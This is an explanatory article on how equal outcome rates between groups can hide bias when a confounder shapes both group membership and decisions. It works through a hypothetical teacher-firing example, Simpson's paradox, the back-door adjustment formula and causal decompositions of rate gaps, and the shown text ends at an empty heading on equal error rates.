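# How equal outcome rates can hide bias when a confounder shapes both group membership and decisions

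## Rate checks, confounders and three meanings of bias

A rate check is a simple test for unfairness in a process that makes decisions about people. It compares the share of one group that receives some outcome with the share of another group that receives it, for instance the share of female applicants an employer hires with the share of male applicants. Write A for the group attribute, with 0 for one group and 1 for the other, and Y for the outcome, with 1 for a person who receives it and 0 for a person who does not. The two shares are then the conditional probabilities P(Y=1 | A=0) and P(Y=1 | A=1), where the upright bar reads "given". The process passes if

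P(Y=1 | A=0) = P(Y=1 | A=1).

Researchers call this condition statistical parity or demographic parity, and the difference between the two shares is the rate gap. The survey *Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi, 2020) lists it among the most commonly accepted notions of fairness. In the survey's toy dataset, a hiring system selects 4 of 7 men (57%) and 2 of 5 women (40%). The rate gap is 17 percentage points, so the system fails statistical parity.

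The check needs no record of who deserved the outcome, which helps when such records are unreliable. Makhlouf and colleagues give the example of arrests as a measure of crime. Police send more officers into minority districts and so make more arrests there, whatever the rate of offending. But an unfair process can also pass the check easily. An employer can choose carefully among the men, pick women at random, and still hire equal proportions of both.

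Regulators and employers both use rate checks. New York City's Local Law 144 bars employers from using an automated hiring tool unless it has had a bias audit in the past year. The New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) describes the law as the first of its kind in the United States. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the audit must at a minimum report selection or scoring rates and impact ratios (one group's rate divided by the highest group's rate) by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The auditor may pool records from several employers, even if they hired for different types of position. Dunham (2026), in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, observes that many employers go no further than a vendor's report that the tool passed.

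### Three meanings of "bias"

Whether passing a rate check rules out bias depends on what "bias" means, and the word has many meanings. In *Bias in Machine Learning*, Hellström, Dignum and Bensch (2020) use a taxonomy to sort its meanings within that field alone. Three of them matter for rate checks.

**Bias can mean a difference in rates.** In this sense, a tool that selects 57% of men and 40% of women is biased, whatever the reason for the difference. The rate check measures the difference directly but can't identify its cause.

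Bias can mean **an effect of the group attribute on the decision**. In this sense, a decision is biased if it would have come out differently had the person belonged to the other group. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025) traces this causal notion through social science, computer science and US law. Audit studies are based on it. For example, experimenters might send employers applications that differ only in a sign of the applicant's race. Courts apply it as a "but-for" test, in which they consider whether the outcome would have changed if one thing had been different.

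**The error of an estimate.** In statistics, bias is the difference between the expected value of an estimate and the quantity it is supposed to estimate. *Dissecting Causal Biases* (Binkytė, Zhioua and Turki, 2023) uses "bias" only in this sense and calls unjust treatment "discrimination". A "biased estimate of discrimination" is therefore a figure that gets the amount of discrimination wrong.

People often use phrases such as "biased data" to mean several things at once. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (2018) distinguishes statistical bias, a mismatch between the sample and the world as it is, from societal bias, an objectionable feature of the world that the data record correctly. The arrest figures involve both, because racist policing is a fact about society and also makes arrests a poor measure of crime.

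From here on, "bias" means an effect of the group attribute on the decision, unless otherwise noted. A "rate gap" is a difference in rates between groups. Whether a process with no rate gap can still have a bias depends on what else influences the group attribute and the decision.

### Confounders, mediators and colliders

A causal graph draws each variable as a point, with an arrow from one variable to another where the first is assumed to influence the second directly. Binkyte, Grozdanovski and Zhioua (2022), in *On the Need and Applicability of Causality for Fair Machine Learning*, use a hypothetical hiring system to show three small graphs under which a rate check can be misleading. The outcome Y is whether the system selects a candidate for the next stage. The group attribute A is the candidate's political belief, liberal (0) or conservative (1), and someone suspects that the system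 favours one group.

A confounder C influences both the attribute A and the outcome Y (C → A, C → Y), and A may also influence Y directly (A → Y). In the example, let C be socio-economic status. Richer candidates tend to be more conservative. They also tend to have attended more reputable universities and taken expensive training, which raises their chance of selection. Conservatives will then have a higher selection rate than liberals even if politics has no effect on the system's decisions. If the system does penalise conservatives, the penalty brings their selection rate closer to the liberals' rate, so a smaller gap would indicate more bias.

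*Mediator: A → M → Y, and possibly A → Y.* A mediator lies on the way from the attribute to the outcome. Political belief may influence how much community service a candidate does, and an employer may give weight to community service. It may also influence where a candidate lives, and the employer may look at home addresses. Both routes carry a genuine effect of belief on selection. They differ in whether the employer can defend them: Binkyte and colleagues treat community service as an acceptable reason for a disparity and home address as a mere stand-in for politics. That is a judgement about fairness, and no arrow in the graph settles it. (The department to which a student applied, in the well-known Berkeley admissions data, usually appears as a mediator too.)

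In a collider (A → W ← Y), political belief (A) and selection for the job (Y) both affect a third variable (W), such as activism in a labour union. Liberals are more likely to be active in a union, and so are people who got the job. This doesn't affect a rate check on all candidates, but a check based on union records can mislead, because being liberal and being selected each make a person more likely to appear in them. In an extreme case, the system selects half of the liberals and half of the conservatives, and the records include every liberal but only the conservatives who were selected. The records will then show a selection rate of 50% for liberals and 100% for conservatives, even though belief has no effect on selection.

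To measure the whole effect of belief on selection, an auditor should compare candidates of equal socio-economic status, because differences in status would otherwise confound the comparison. The auditor should not compare only candidates with equal community service, which would remove part of the effect being measured, or restrict the data by union activism. Controlling for every available variable would therefore be a mistake for two of these three variables.

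### Observing a group and setting a group

We can describe the distortion from a confounder exactly by distinguishing between observing that A has some value and setting A to that value. P(Y=1 | A=1) is the selection rate among people who are conservative. These people are richer than average, so the rate mixes the effect of being conservative with the effect of being rich. P(Y=1 | do(A=1)) is the selection rate if everyone in the population were conservative and each person's socio-economic status stayed the same. On the graph, do(A=1) deletes every arrow that points into A and keeps all the others. Socio-economic status then no longer affects who is conservative, but it still affects who is selected.

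The average effect of the attribute is the difference between two such settings:

P(Y=1 | do(A=1)) − P(Y=1 | do(A=0)).

When a single number has to represent bias, "bias" refers to this average effect. It includes every route from A to Y, direct or through mediators, except the route through the confounder. Binkytė and colleagues define confounding bias as the rate gap minus this average effect. This is bias in the statistical sense, meaning the error from treating the rate gap as the effect.

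Nobody can assign political beliefs at random, let alone race or sex, so an auditor usually has to work out the do-quantities from ordinary records. To see how, start with the observed rate. It is an average over the strata of C (the parts of the population that share one value of the confounder), weighted by how common each stratum is *within the group*:

P(Y=1 | A=a) = Σ_c P(Y=1 | A=a, C=c) · P(C=c | A=a).

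Setting A leaves the selection process alone, so the rate inside each stratum stays the same. What changes is the mix of strata. If everyone is conservative, then the conservatives are exactly as rich as the population, and the weights become those of the *whole population*:

P(Y=1 | do(A=a)) = Σ_c P(Y=1 | A=a, C=c) · P(C=c).

This is the adjustment formula, or back-door formula. The two lines differ only in their last factor. If the groups have the same mix of strata, those factors are equal and the rate gap equals the average effect.

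The formula assumes that A and Y have no common causes other than C, which no calculation on the same records can confirm. If family connections also influence both political belief and selection, and the auditor has not recorded them, the adjusted figure is off by an unknown amount. A must also not influence C, or the adjustment would remove part of A's effect on Y. Finally, each stratum must contain members of both groups, because otherwise one of the rates in the sum is undefined.

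### Simpson's paradox

Two groups can have equal outcome rates in a whole population but different rates in every subpopulation. This is one form of Simpson's paradox, in which dividing a population into subpopulations makes an association between two variables appear, disappear or reverse. Karl Pearson and George Udny Yule described it around 1900, and the name comes from a 1951 paper by the statistician Edward Simpson. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) opens with figures from that paper on 52 patients, some of whom received a medical treatment while the rest formed an untreated control group.

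| | All patients who recovered | Men who recovered | Women who recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment | 20 of 40 (50%) | 8 of 13 (61.5%) | 12 of 27 (44.4%) |
| Control | 6 of 12 (50%) | 4 of 7 (57.1%) | 2 of 5 (40.0%) |

Overall, the treatment appears useless, since 50% of patients recovered with or without it. Yet treated men recovered more often than untreated men, and treated women recovered more often than untreated women. Men recovered more often than women whether or not they had the treatment, and they make up 7 of the 12 control patients but only 13 of the 40 treated ones. The larger share of men raises the control group's recovery rate, which in these figures exactly offsets the benefit of the treatment.

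Gender is a confounder in this example, so the adjustment formula applies if one assumes that there are no others. The population is 20 men and 32 women. With those weights for both groups, the recovery rate under treatment is

(8/13 × 20/52) + (12/27 × 32/52) ≈ 51.0%,

and the rate under control is

(4/7 × 20/52) + (2/5 × 32/52) ≈ 46.6%.

The average effect is about 4.4 percentage points, where the raw comparison gave zero. (With so few patients, chance could easily produce a difference of this size. The encyclopedia takes the frequencies as the true probabilities for the sake of the example.)

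The divided figures are not always the right ones to use. If the same counts came from splitting patients by high and low blood pressure *after* the treatment, and the treatment works partly by changing blood pressure, then blood pressure is a mediator. Comparing patients with equal blood pressure would remove part of the treatment's effect. If nothing else confounds the comparison, the overall figures are right and the treatment has no net effect. A mediator graph can generate any data that a confounder graph can, so choosing between the two readings requires knowledge of how the process works.

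Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who developed the do-notation, thinks the paradox surprises people because they confuse observing a variable with setting it. If an action makes recovery more likely among both men and women, and does not change how many men and women there are, it must make recovery more likely overall. This principle holds for do(A=a), but people also apply it to observed rates, where it fails. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also covers Aris Spanos's competing view that the paradox arises from a misspecified statistical model.

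The medical table also illustrates a rate check if group membership replaces treatment, the decision replaces recovery, and a confounder replaces gender. An auditor who looks at the first column sees statistical parity, but in both strata members of the same group receive the decision more often. In the teacher-firing example, the confounder is the school's location.

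## The teacher-firing example, step by step

Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi (2020), in *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions*, invented the teacher-firing example to show why a fairness check must account for causes. In the example, a school district uses an automated system to decide which teachers to fire at the end of each year. The researchers mention suspected bias in real systems of this kind, such as IMPACT in Washington DC, but the numbers in the example are hypothetical.

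The system uses two facts about each teacher. The location of her school, C, is either a low-income neighbourhood (0) or a high-income one (1). The initial level of her class, A, is the average score of her students at the start of the year, either low (0) or high (1). The outcome Y is 1 if the system fires her and 0 if it keeps her. Someone suspects that the system is more likely to fire a teacher who starts the year with a low-level class. That would be unfair, because the students reached that level before she taught them. The group attribute is therefore the initial level of a teacher's class, rather than a personal trait such as race or sex.

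Location influences class level (C → A), because students in richer neighbourhoods have more advantages and typically do better at school. Location also influences firing (C → Y), and class level may too (A → Y). Makhlouf and colleagues assume that only location influences class level and that firing depends only on location and class level. Location is therefore the only confounder, and the adjustment formula gives the exact effect of class level on firing.

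### Equal firing rates

Half of the schools are in poor areas and half in rich ones. In poor areas 80% of classes are low-level, and in rich areas 80% are high-level. It follows that half of all classes are low-level. For a district with 10,000 teachers, the survey's probabilities give these headcounts:

| | Fired, low-level class | Fired, high-level class |
|---|---|---|
| Poor areas | 40 of 4,000 (1%) | 20 of 1,000 (2%) |
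| Rich areas | 250 of 1,000 (25%) | 270 of 4,000 (6.75%) |
| Whole district | 290 of 5,000 (5.8%) | 290 of 5,000 (5.8%) |

The rate gap is exactly zero, so the system satisfies statistical parity. (The 6.75% figure makes the match exact. At 7%, the system would fire 300 teachers with high-level classes, or 6%.) Yet in rich areas, a teacher with a low-level class is 3.7 times as likely to be fired as one with a high-level class.

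The bottom row doesn't show this because the two groups mostly work in different places. Most teachers with high-level classes work in rich areas, where the system fires 520 of the 5,000 teachers (10.4%), while most teachers with low-level classes work in poor areas, where it fires only 60 of the 5,000 (1.2%). An auditor who compared firing rates by location instead of class level would find a gap of 9.2 percentage points.

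The rate check misses the problem because the system also fires 270 teachers with high-level classes in rich areas. Makhlouf and colleagues explain the failure slightly differently. They say that very few teachers in rich areas have low-level classes, so the exceptionally high firing rate of 25% applies to few people. This is only part of the reason, because those few teachers account for 250 of the 290 dismissals among teachers with low-level classes, and all 250 count towards the observed rate. If the system fired 2% of teachers with high-level classes in every area, the rate check would show a gap between 5.8% and 2%, even with the same number of teachers with low-level classes in rich areas.

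The survey also goes too far in claiming that any fairness notion based solely on correlation will fail to detect such a bias. An auditor can find the 18-point difference in rich areas from observed rates alone, by comparing the two groups separately in poor and rich areas. But the auditor needs causal knowledge to decide which factor to divide the data by and how to interpret the results.

### Setting the class level

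To measure the effect of class level, Makhlouf and colleagues imagine giving every teacher a low-level class and then giving every teacher a high-level class. The teachers stay at their schools, and the system keeps the same four firing rates. The survey calls the system fair if it would fire the same share of teachers either way. Half of the teachers work in each kind of area, so the adjustment formula gives

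P(Y=1 | do(A=0)) = 0.01 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.13

P(Y=1 | do(A=1)) = 0.02 × 0.5 + 0.0675 × 0.5 = 0.04375.

The system would fire 1,300 of the 10,000 teachers if they all had low-level classes and about 438 if they all had high-level classes. A low-level class raises the risk of dismissal by 8.6 percentage points on average. (The average effect as defined earlier is minus 8.6 points, since it subtracts the rate for A=0 from the rate for A=1. The rest of the teacher example subtracts the other way round, which is easier with a harmful outcome.) The observed gap is zero because confounding of equal size offsets this effect.

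A district couldn't give all its teachers low-level classes without replacing many of its students, but it could get the same percentages by using a lottery with the students it has. Suppose it mixed students across neighbourhoods so that chance alone decided which teachers got low-level classes. Each of the four cells of the table would then have 2,500 teachers. If the firing rate in each cell stayed the same, the system would fire 25 + 625 = 650 of the 5,000 teachers with low-level classes, or 13%, and about 219 of the 5,000 with high-level classes, or 4.4%.

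The lottery would leave the number of low-level classes unchanged, but total dismissals would rise from 580 to about 869. This is because 2,500 teachers in rich areas would have low-level classes, up from 1,000, and the system dismisses teachers in that group at the highest rate.

### A mistake in the survey's first equation

The preprint of the survey, which the *Journal of Logical and Algebraic Methods in Programming* later published as *When causality meets fairness* (Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi, 2024), gives the following equation for the observed firing rates:

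P(Y=1 | A=a) = Σ_c P(Y=1 | A=a, C=c) · P(A=a | C=c).

The last factor is wrong. It should be P(C=c | A=a), the share of teachers with class level a who work in area c. The printed factor is the share of teachers in area c who have class level a. Bayes' rule relates the two:

P(C=c | A=a) = P(A=a | C=c) · P(C=c) / P(A=a).

In the example, P(C=c) and P(A=a) are both 0.5, so they cancel and the wrong factor has the right value. The observed rates of 5.8% are therefore correct. The equation for the adjusted rates uses the right weights, P(C=c), so the mistake does not affect the survey's conclusion.

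It would matter to anyone who reused the equation on other data. Suppose 70% of the teachers work in poor areas and the other probabilities stay the same. Of 10,000 teachers, 6,200 now have low-level classes. The system fires 206 of them (3.3%) and 190 of the 3,800 teachers with high-level classes (5%). The printed equation still gives 5.8% for both groups because it does not depend on how many teachers work in each kind of area, so an auditor who relied on it would wrongly report equal rates.

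The printed weights may not add up to one. If 80% of the classes in poor areas and 40% of those in rich areas were low-level, the weights for the low-level group would add up to 1.2, so the result would not be a weighted average.

### Which teachers are worse off

Makhlouf and colleagues conclude that the system is biased against teachers whose classes start at a low level. This is true on average but false for most of these teachers. Of the 5,000 teachers with low-level classes, 4,000 work in poor areas, where the system fires 1% of teachers with low-level classes and 2% of those with high-level classes. In poor areas, then, having a low-level class halves the risk of being fired. Only the 1,000 teachers with low-level classes in rich areas are at a disadvantage.

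The system can also be described as harder on teachers whose classes are unusual for the neighbourhood, meaning high-level classes in poor areas and low-level classes in rich ones. The example is invented, and the survey gives no reason for this pattern. In a real audit, the description would matter because an investigator who had read only that the system was biased against low-level classes might look for a rule that penalises low scores everywhere, which this system does not have.

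Because the effect differs between areas, its average depends on how many teachers work in each. A low-level class changes the risk of dismissal by −1 point in poor areas and by +18.25 points in rich areas. If w is the share of teachers in rich areas, the average change in percentage points is

−1 × (1 − w) + 18.25 × w = 19.25w − 1.

The 8.6 points come from setting w to 0.5, the share among all teachers. One could equally well use the share among the teachers who actually have low-level classes, or among those who have high-level classes:

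| Whose mix of schools | Share in rich areas | Fired if all had low-level classes | Fired if all had high-level classes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teachers with low-level classes | 20% | 5.8% | 2.95% | 2.9 points |
| All teachers | 50% | 13% | 4.375% | 8.6 points |
| Teachers with high-level classes | 80% | 20.2% | 5.8% | 14.4 points |

All three differences are correct, but they measure different things. A union might want to know how many teachers lost their jobs because they taught low-level classes, and the first row gives the net figure. The system fired 290 teachers with low-level classes, and it would have fired about 148 of them if they had taught high-level classes at the same schools. The net loss is about 142 jobs, which is roughly 182 extra dismissals in rich areas minus the 40 that low-level classes prevented in poor areas.

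The last row shows the teachers with high-level classes. The system also fired 290 of them, but it would have fired 1,010 if they had taught low-level classes, so teaching high-level classes saved 720 jobs. The effect in the other group was only 142 jobs. The gap is so large because most teachers with high-level classes work in rich areas, where class level matters most. The average effect for the whole district combines both groups, and it is three times the average effect on the teachers with low-level classes, the group the suspicion was about.

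The average effect changes direction when w, the share of teachers in rich areas, is about 5.2%. Below that share, the same system with the same four firing rates would be biased, on average, against teachers with *high-level* classes. A district that bought the system therefore could not rely on an average effect measured elsewhere. It would need the separate figures for poor and rich areas and its own mix of schools.

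### The hiring rule that inspired the example

Makhlouf and colleagues based their example on a hypothetical hiring rule that *Fair Inference on Outcomes* (Nabi and Shpitser, 2018) used to make a similar argument. Some US states prohibit discrimination because of past convictions. In the hiring example, the group attribute is whether an applicant has a conviction, the outcome is whether the employer hires the applicant, and the confounder is gender. Men are more likely than women to have convictions, and the rule also treats men and women differently.

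Half of the applicants are men. Among the men 99% have a conviction, and among the women 1% do. (The paper describes the applicants as mostly people with convictions, but these figures imply that exactly half have one.) With 20,000 applicants, the results are:

| | Hired, with a conviction | Hired, without a conviction |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 594 of 9,900 (6%) | 20 of 100 (20%) |
| Women | 1 of 100 (1%) | 495 of 9,900 (5%) |
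| All applicants | 595 of 10,000 (5.95%) | 515 of 10,000 (5.15%) |

People with convictions do slightly better overall. The hiring rule also satisfies the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's 80% guideline, under which a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate is a sign of possible discrimination. The lower rate here is 87% of the higher one.

Nabi and Shpitser propose a different test. They imagine a randomised trial that assigns convictions to applicants by chance, and they call the rule fair if it would then hire equal shares of people with and without convictions. The adjustment formula gives hiring rates of 3.5% with a conviction and 12.5% without, so a conviction lowers an applicant's chance of being hired by 9 percentage points on average. The raw figures hide this because men are hired at higher rates and nearly everyone with a conviction is a man.

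In this case "biased against people with convictions" is a fair summary. A conviction reduces the hiring rate from 20% to 6% among men and from 5% to 1% among women. The average reduction is 13.9 points if we use the mix of men and women among people with convictions, and 4.1 points if we use the mix among people without, but a conviction is a disadvantage for any mix. Makhlouf and colleagues kept the structure of the example but changed the numbers so that the effect runs in opposite directions in the two strata. Their one-line summary is therefore less accurate than it would have been for the original.

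The hiring example needs a much stronger link between the confounder and the group attribute than the teacher example does. If 80% of men and 20% of women had convictions, as strong a link as in the teacher example, the employer would hire 5% of applicants with convictions and 8% of those without, and the rule would fail the 80% guideline. Nabi and Shpitser acknowledge that their probabilities are extreme, but argue that measures of association will mislead in milder cases too. They also consider simply taking gender into account, but reply that this does not work in general because some relevant factors cannot be measured.

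The hiring rates in the same table also narrowly pass a check on gender. The employer hires 6.14% of men and 4.96% of women, a ratio of 81%. Yet it hires men at six times the rate of women among people with convictions, and at four times the rate among people without. A conviction is a mediator of gender's effect on hiring. Men are much more likely to have convictions, which offsets most of the advantage that the rule gives them.

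The blog post *Causality, Fairness, and Statistical Parity* reworks the hiring example with education as the confounder. Its numbers, for 1,000 candidates, have the same kind of reversal as the teacher example:

| | Hired, with a conviction | Hired, without a conviction |
|---|---|---|
| Did not finish high school | 68 of 170 (40%) | 3 of 30 (10%) |
| Finished high school | 4 of 80 (5%) | 216 of 720 (30%) |
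| All candidates | 72 of 250 (28.8%) | 219 of 750 (29.2%) |

The overall rates are almost equal. After adjusting for education, the rates are 12% for people with a conviction and 26% for people without one, and the post concludes that the algorithm discriminates against people with convictions.

The choice of weights matters even more here than it does for the teachers. The algorithm hires 72 of the 250 candidates who have convictions. If they had the same education but no convictions, it would hire 10% of the 170 who did not finish high school and 30% of the 80 who did, or 41 people in total. As a group, they get 31 more jobs because of their convictions, a gain of 12.4 percentage points. The average penalty of 14 points for having a conviction comes entirely from the 750 candidates who have none. The algorithm hires 219 of them and would hire only 48 if they had convictions. It would be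 strange to tell the 250 that they lost jobs as a group because of their convictions, although the algorithm did treat the 80 high-school graduates among them very badly.

The post then reverses one arrow in the graph, so that a conviction influences whether a person finishes high school. Education is now a mediator, like blood pressure in the medical example, so the right comparison is between the overall rates of 28.8% and 29.2%. The same 1,000 records now imply almost no average effect. The post describes this graph as less plausible than the original, though it would make sense for people convicted as teenagers. In the teacher example, reversing the arrow would mean that a class's level determines its school's neighbourhood, so treating location as a confounder is much safer than treating education as one.

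## Splitting a rate gap into an effect and a confounded part

Any rate gap is the sum of an effect of the attribute and a part that comes from confounding. To separate them, we need the rate that one group would have with the other group's attribute value. Write Y₀ for the outcome a person would have if A were set to 0, and Y₁ for the outcome with A set to 1. P(Y₀=1 | A=1) is then the share of group 1 that would receive the outcome if the same people, in the same circumstances, had A=0. Subtracting this rate from the rate gap and adding it back gives

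P(Y=1 | A=1) − P(Y=1 | A=0)
= [P(Y=1 | A=1) − P(Y₀=1 | A=1)] + [P(Y₀=1 | A=1) − P(Y=1 | A=0)].

The first bracket compares group 1 with itself, with and without the attribute, so it is the effect of the attribute on that group. The second bracket compares the two groups when both have A=0. The attribute can't cause that difference, so it is the confounded part.

In the teacher example, the system fires 5.8% of each group, and it would fire 20.2% of the teachers with high-level classes if they had low-level ones. The identity becomes

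0 = (0.058 − 0.202) + (0.202 − 0.058) = −0.144 + 0.144.

(From here on, the teacher figures are high-level minus low-level, so a negative effect means that a high-level class lowers the risk of dismissal.)

The identity is arithmetic and holds under any causal graph. An auditor needs causal assumptions to estimate the 20.2%, which nobody can observe. The estimate is right only if location is the sole confounder. If there is another, the auditor will overstate one part and understate the other by the same amount. The parts will still add up to the observed gap, so a correct sum is not evidence that the split is right.

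### How large the confounded part is

Binkytė and colleagues work with the average effect on the whole population and derive a formula for what remains of the rate gap. It covers the case where A, C and Y each have two values. Let α and β be the outcome rates for A=0 in the strata C=0 and C=1, and let γ and δ be the corresponding rates for A=1. If the two groups are the same size,

rate gap − average effect = (1 − P(C=0 | A=0) − P(C=1)) × (α − β + γ − δ).

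For the teachers this is

(1 − 0.8 − 0.5) × (0.01 − 0.25 + 0.02 − 0.0675) = (−0.3) × (−0.2875) = 0.08625.

The average effect is −0.08625, so the rate gap is zero.

In *Causal Fairness Analysis*, Plečko and Bareinboim (2022) divide the same remainder between the groups by comparing each group's observed rate with an adjusted rate, the rate if everyone had that group's attribute value. The system fires 5.8% of the teachers with low-level classes but would fire 13% of all teachers if they all had such classes, so the observed rate is 7.2 points below the adjusted one. For high-level classes, the observed rate is 1.4 points above the adjusted one. Most of the remainder therefore comes from the low-level group, whose teachers mostly work where the system rarely fires anyone.

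Binkytė and colleagues also give a longer formula for groups of unequal size. Its terms can be regrouped into a form that is easier to interpret:

confounded part = [P(C=1 | A=1) − P(C=1 | A=0)] × [P(A=1) × (β − α) + P(A=0) × (δ − γ)].

The first factor is the difference between the groups' mixes of strata, which is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 for the teachers. The second is the confounder's influence on the outcome, averaged over the two attribute values. Working in a rich area raises the risk of dismissal by 24 percentage points for a teacher with a low-level class and by 4.75 for one with a high-level class, an average of 14.375.

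The same multiplication works for the effect on either group alone, but with only one of the two location influences:

| Effect on | Effect of a high-level class | Influence of location | Confounded part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teachers with high-level classes | −14.4 points | 24 points | 0.6 × 24 = 14.4 points |
| Teachers with low-level classes | −2.85 points | 4.75 points | 0.6 × 4.75 = 2.85 points |
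| All teachers | −8.625 points | 14.375 points | 0.6 × 14.375 = 8.625 points |

The confounded part is zero if either factor is zero. The first factor is zero if location is unrelated to class level, as it would be if a lottery assigned students to schools. The second is zero if location does not influence firing, or if its influences at the two class levels cancel out.

Suppose the firing rates for high-level classes were 26% in poor areas and 2% in rich ones, with the rates for low-level classes unchanged. Working in a rich area would raise the risk of being fired by 24 points for teachers with low-level classes and lower it by 24 points for teachers with high-level classes. The system would fire 6.8% of teachers with high-level classes and 5.8% of those with low-level classes. This 1-point rate gap would equal the average effect, but it would still summarize the system badly, because a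 high-level class would raise the risk by 25 points in poor areas and lower it by 23 in rich ones.

The formula also limits how much a two-valued confounder can hide. Neither factor can be larger than 1, so their product can't be larger than either one. To hide an average effect of 8.6 points, the groups' location mixes must differ by at least 8.6 points, and location must also change the firing rate by at least that much on average. If the mixes differ by only 3 points, the confounder can hide an average effect of at most 3 points.

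### The linear version

If the attribute and the outcome are continuous, such as a class's average score and a teacher's evaluation score, the slope of a regression of Y on A takes the place of the rate gap. Suppose all relationships are linear, and standardise each variable to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Binkytė and colleagues show that

slope = effect of A on Y + (effect of C on A) × (effect of C on Y).

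A bias is completely hidden when the product of the confounder's two effects equals the attribute's effect with the opposite sign. For example, confounder effects of 0.5 and 0.4 hide an effect of −0.2. The confounder must push the attribute and the outcome in the same direction to hide a negative effect, and in opposite directions to hide a positive one.

A second confounder that is independent of the first adds a second product to the confounded part. Two confounders can therefore together hide a bias that neither would hide alone, or they can offset each other and leave the slope correct.

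If the variables are not standardised, the product must be multiplied by the variance of C divided by the variance of A. In the teacher example these variances are equal. A linear regression gives 0.6 for the effect of location on class level and 0.14375 for the effect of location on firing, and their product is again 0.08625. This exact match depends on the example's symmetry. A linear model assumes that class level has the same effect everywhere, which is false for this system. With a less balanced mix of schools, the model's estimate would therefore generally differ from the average effect.

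### Direct, indirect and spurious parts

The effect of an attribute may itself have several parts, because some of it may pass through mediators. Zhang and Bareinboim (2018), in *Fairness in Decision-Making*, separate these parts with what they call the causal explanation formula. It can be understood as a way of getting from one group's rate to the other's by changing one thing at a time:

| Rate | People | Attribute used in the decision | Mediator |
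|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | Group 0 | 0 | As it would be with A=0 |
| R2 | Group 0 | 1 | As it would be with A=0 |
| R3 | Group 0 | 1 | As it would be with A=1 |
| R4 | Group 1 | 1 | As it would be with A=1 |

R1 and R4 are the observed rates of the two groups. The direct part, R2 − R1, is the change from switching the attribute while each person's mediator stays as it was. The indirect part, R3 − R2, is the further change when the mediator also changes. The spurious part, R4 − R3, compares different people with the same attribute value, so it is the confounded part. The three parts add up to the rate gap, R4 − R1. Zhang and Bareinboim write this sum as "direct minus indirect minus spurious" because they define the last two terms for a switch from 1 to 0.

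Zhang and Bareinboim relate the parts to two doctrines of discrimination law. Disparate treatment, the use of a protected attribute in a decision, corresponds to the direct part. Disparate impact, in which neutral-looking practices harm a group, can involve the other two.

The formula measures the effect on the group it starts from. Zhang and Bareinboim start from the advantaged group, which in the teacher example is the teachers with high-level classes. Switching them to low-level classes raises their risk by 14.4 points, and the spurious part is −14.4 points. The whole effect is direct because the example has no mediator. If the formula starts from the other group, each part is only 2.85 points in size. Two auditors could therefore apply the same formula to the same records and report effects that differ by a factor of about five.

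Zhang and Bareinboim illustrate the spurious part with a company that hires only highly educated applicants. In their hypothetical society, education makes people less religious, and believers tend to live near religious institutions. The company hires every non-believer and no believers, which is the largest possible rate gap. A rejected applicant sues, and an expert witness finds that the total, direct and indirect effects of religion are all zero, because the whole gap comes from education.

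The expert could not have reached this result from the hiring records alone. A gap this large requires education and belief to match perfectly. No level of education then includes both believers and non-believers, so the adjustment formula can't be used to compare them. We know the effect is zero only because the example specifies the company's rule.

Researchers disagree about whether the confounded part is itself unfair. Binkytė and colleagues write that it should not count as discrimination. Zhang and Bareinboim call it "spurious discrimination" and mention redlining, in which banks and insurers deny services to people in certain areas. If the confounded part is not discrimination, the teacher example contains one bias and a measurement error that hides it. If it is, the example contains two kinds of discrimination in opposite directions, and the equal firing rates hide both.

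### The same gap from different causes

A rate gap does not identify the parts that produced it. Plečko and Bareinboim demonstrate this with two models of university admissions, based on the Berkeley data. In both models, 50% of women and 70% of men apply to science departments, and the rest apply to arts and humanities. The percentages below are admission rates:

| | Arts, women / men | Sciences, women / men | All, women / men |
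|---|---|---|---|
| Only department matters | 10% / 10% | 80% / 80% | 45% / 59% |
| Only gender matters | 10% / 24% | 10% / 24% | 10% / 24% |

Both models have a rate gap of 14 points. In the accompanying story, applicants sue the university over this gap, and the applicants' data scientists present the model in which only gender matters. In the other model, which is the true one, the university treats men and women alike within each department, and women have a lower overall admission rate because more of them apply to the departments that reject most applicants.

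The two models in the example have very different overall admission rates, so anyone who looked at the rates as well as the gap could tell them apart. A stronger example would compare the true model with a rule that ignored departments and admitted 45% of women and 59% of men, which would match it on both rates. To distinguish those two, the court would need admission rates by department, and it would have to assume that nothing unrecorded influences both the choice of department and admission.

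Plečko and Bareinboim call a measure admissible for a mechanism if it is always zero when the mechanism is absent, so a nonzero value proves the mechanism exists. Their general result is that the rate gap isn't admissible for direct, indirect or spurious mechanisms, because when any one of them is absent, the other two can still produce a gap.

The admissions case is the reverse of the teacher case, because it has a gap without direct discrimination. Both errors follow from the same sum. In these admissions models,

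rate gap = direct effect of being male + 0.2 × effect of applying to sciences,

where 0.2 is the difference between the shares of men and women who apply to sciences. The true model has 0 + 0.2 × 70 = 14 points, and the false one has 14 + 0.2 × 0 = 14 points. A direct effect of −14 points combined with a department effect of 70 points gives zero. For example, the university could admit 20% of women and 6% of men in arts, and 90% of women and 76% of men in sciences. It would then admit 55% of each group overall, despite a penalty of 14 points for men in every department.

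That penalty is a hidden direct effect. The average effect of gender really is zero, because it includes gender's effect through department, whereas in the teacher example the average effect itself is hidden.

Even after confounding is removed, the average effect can be zero when decisions are biased, because opposite biases can cancel. Plečko and Bareinboim describe a start-up that is 20 points less likely to hire young women than young men, and 20 points less likely to hire older men than older women. Half of the applicants are young, so the average direct effect of gender is zero. They therefore argue for measuring effects in narrower groups. Among women alone, the effect is between 3 and 4 points because the female applicants are younger on average, and within each age group it is 20 points.

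The start-up would also pass a check for equal hiring rates, although Plečko and Bareinboim do not mention this. Their probabilities imply that it hires about 13% of both women and men. An auditor would get zero for both the gap in hiring rates and the average effect after adjusting for age.

### Equal error rates

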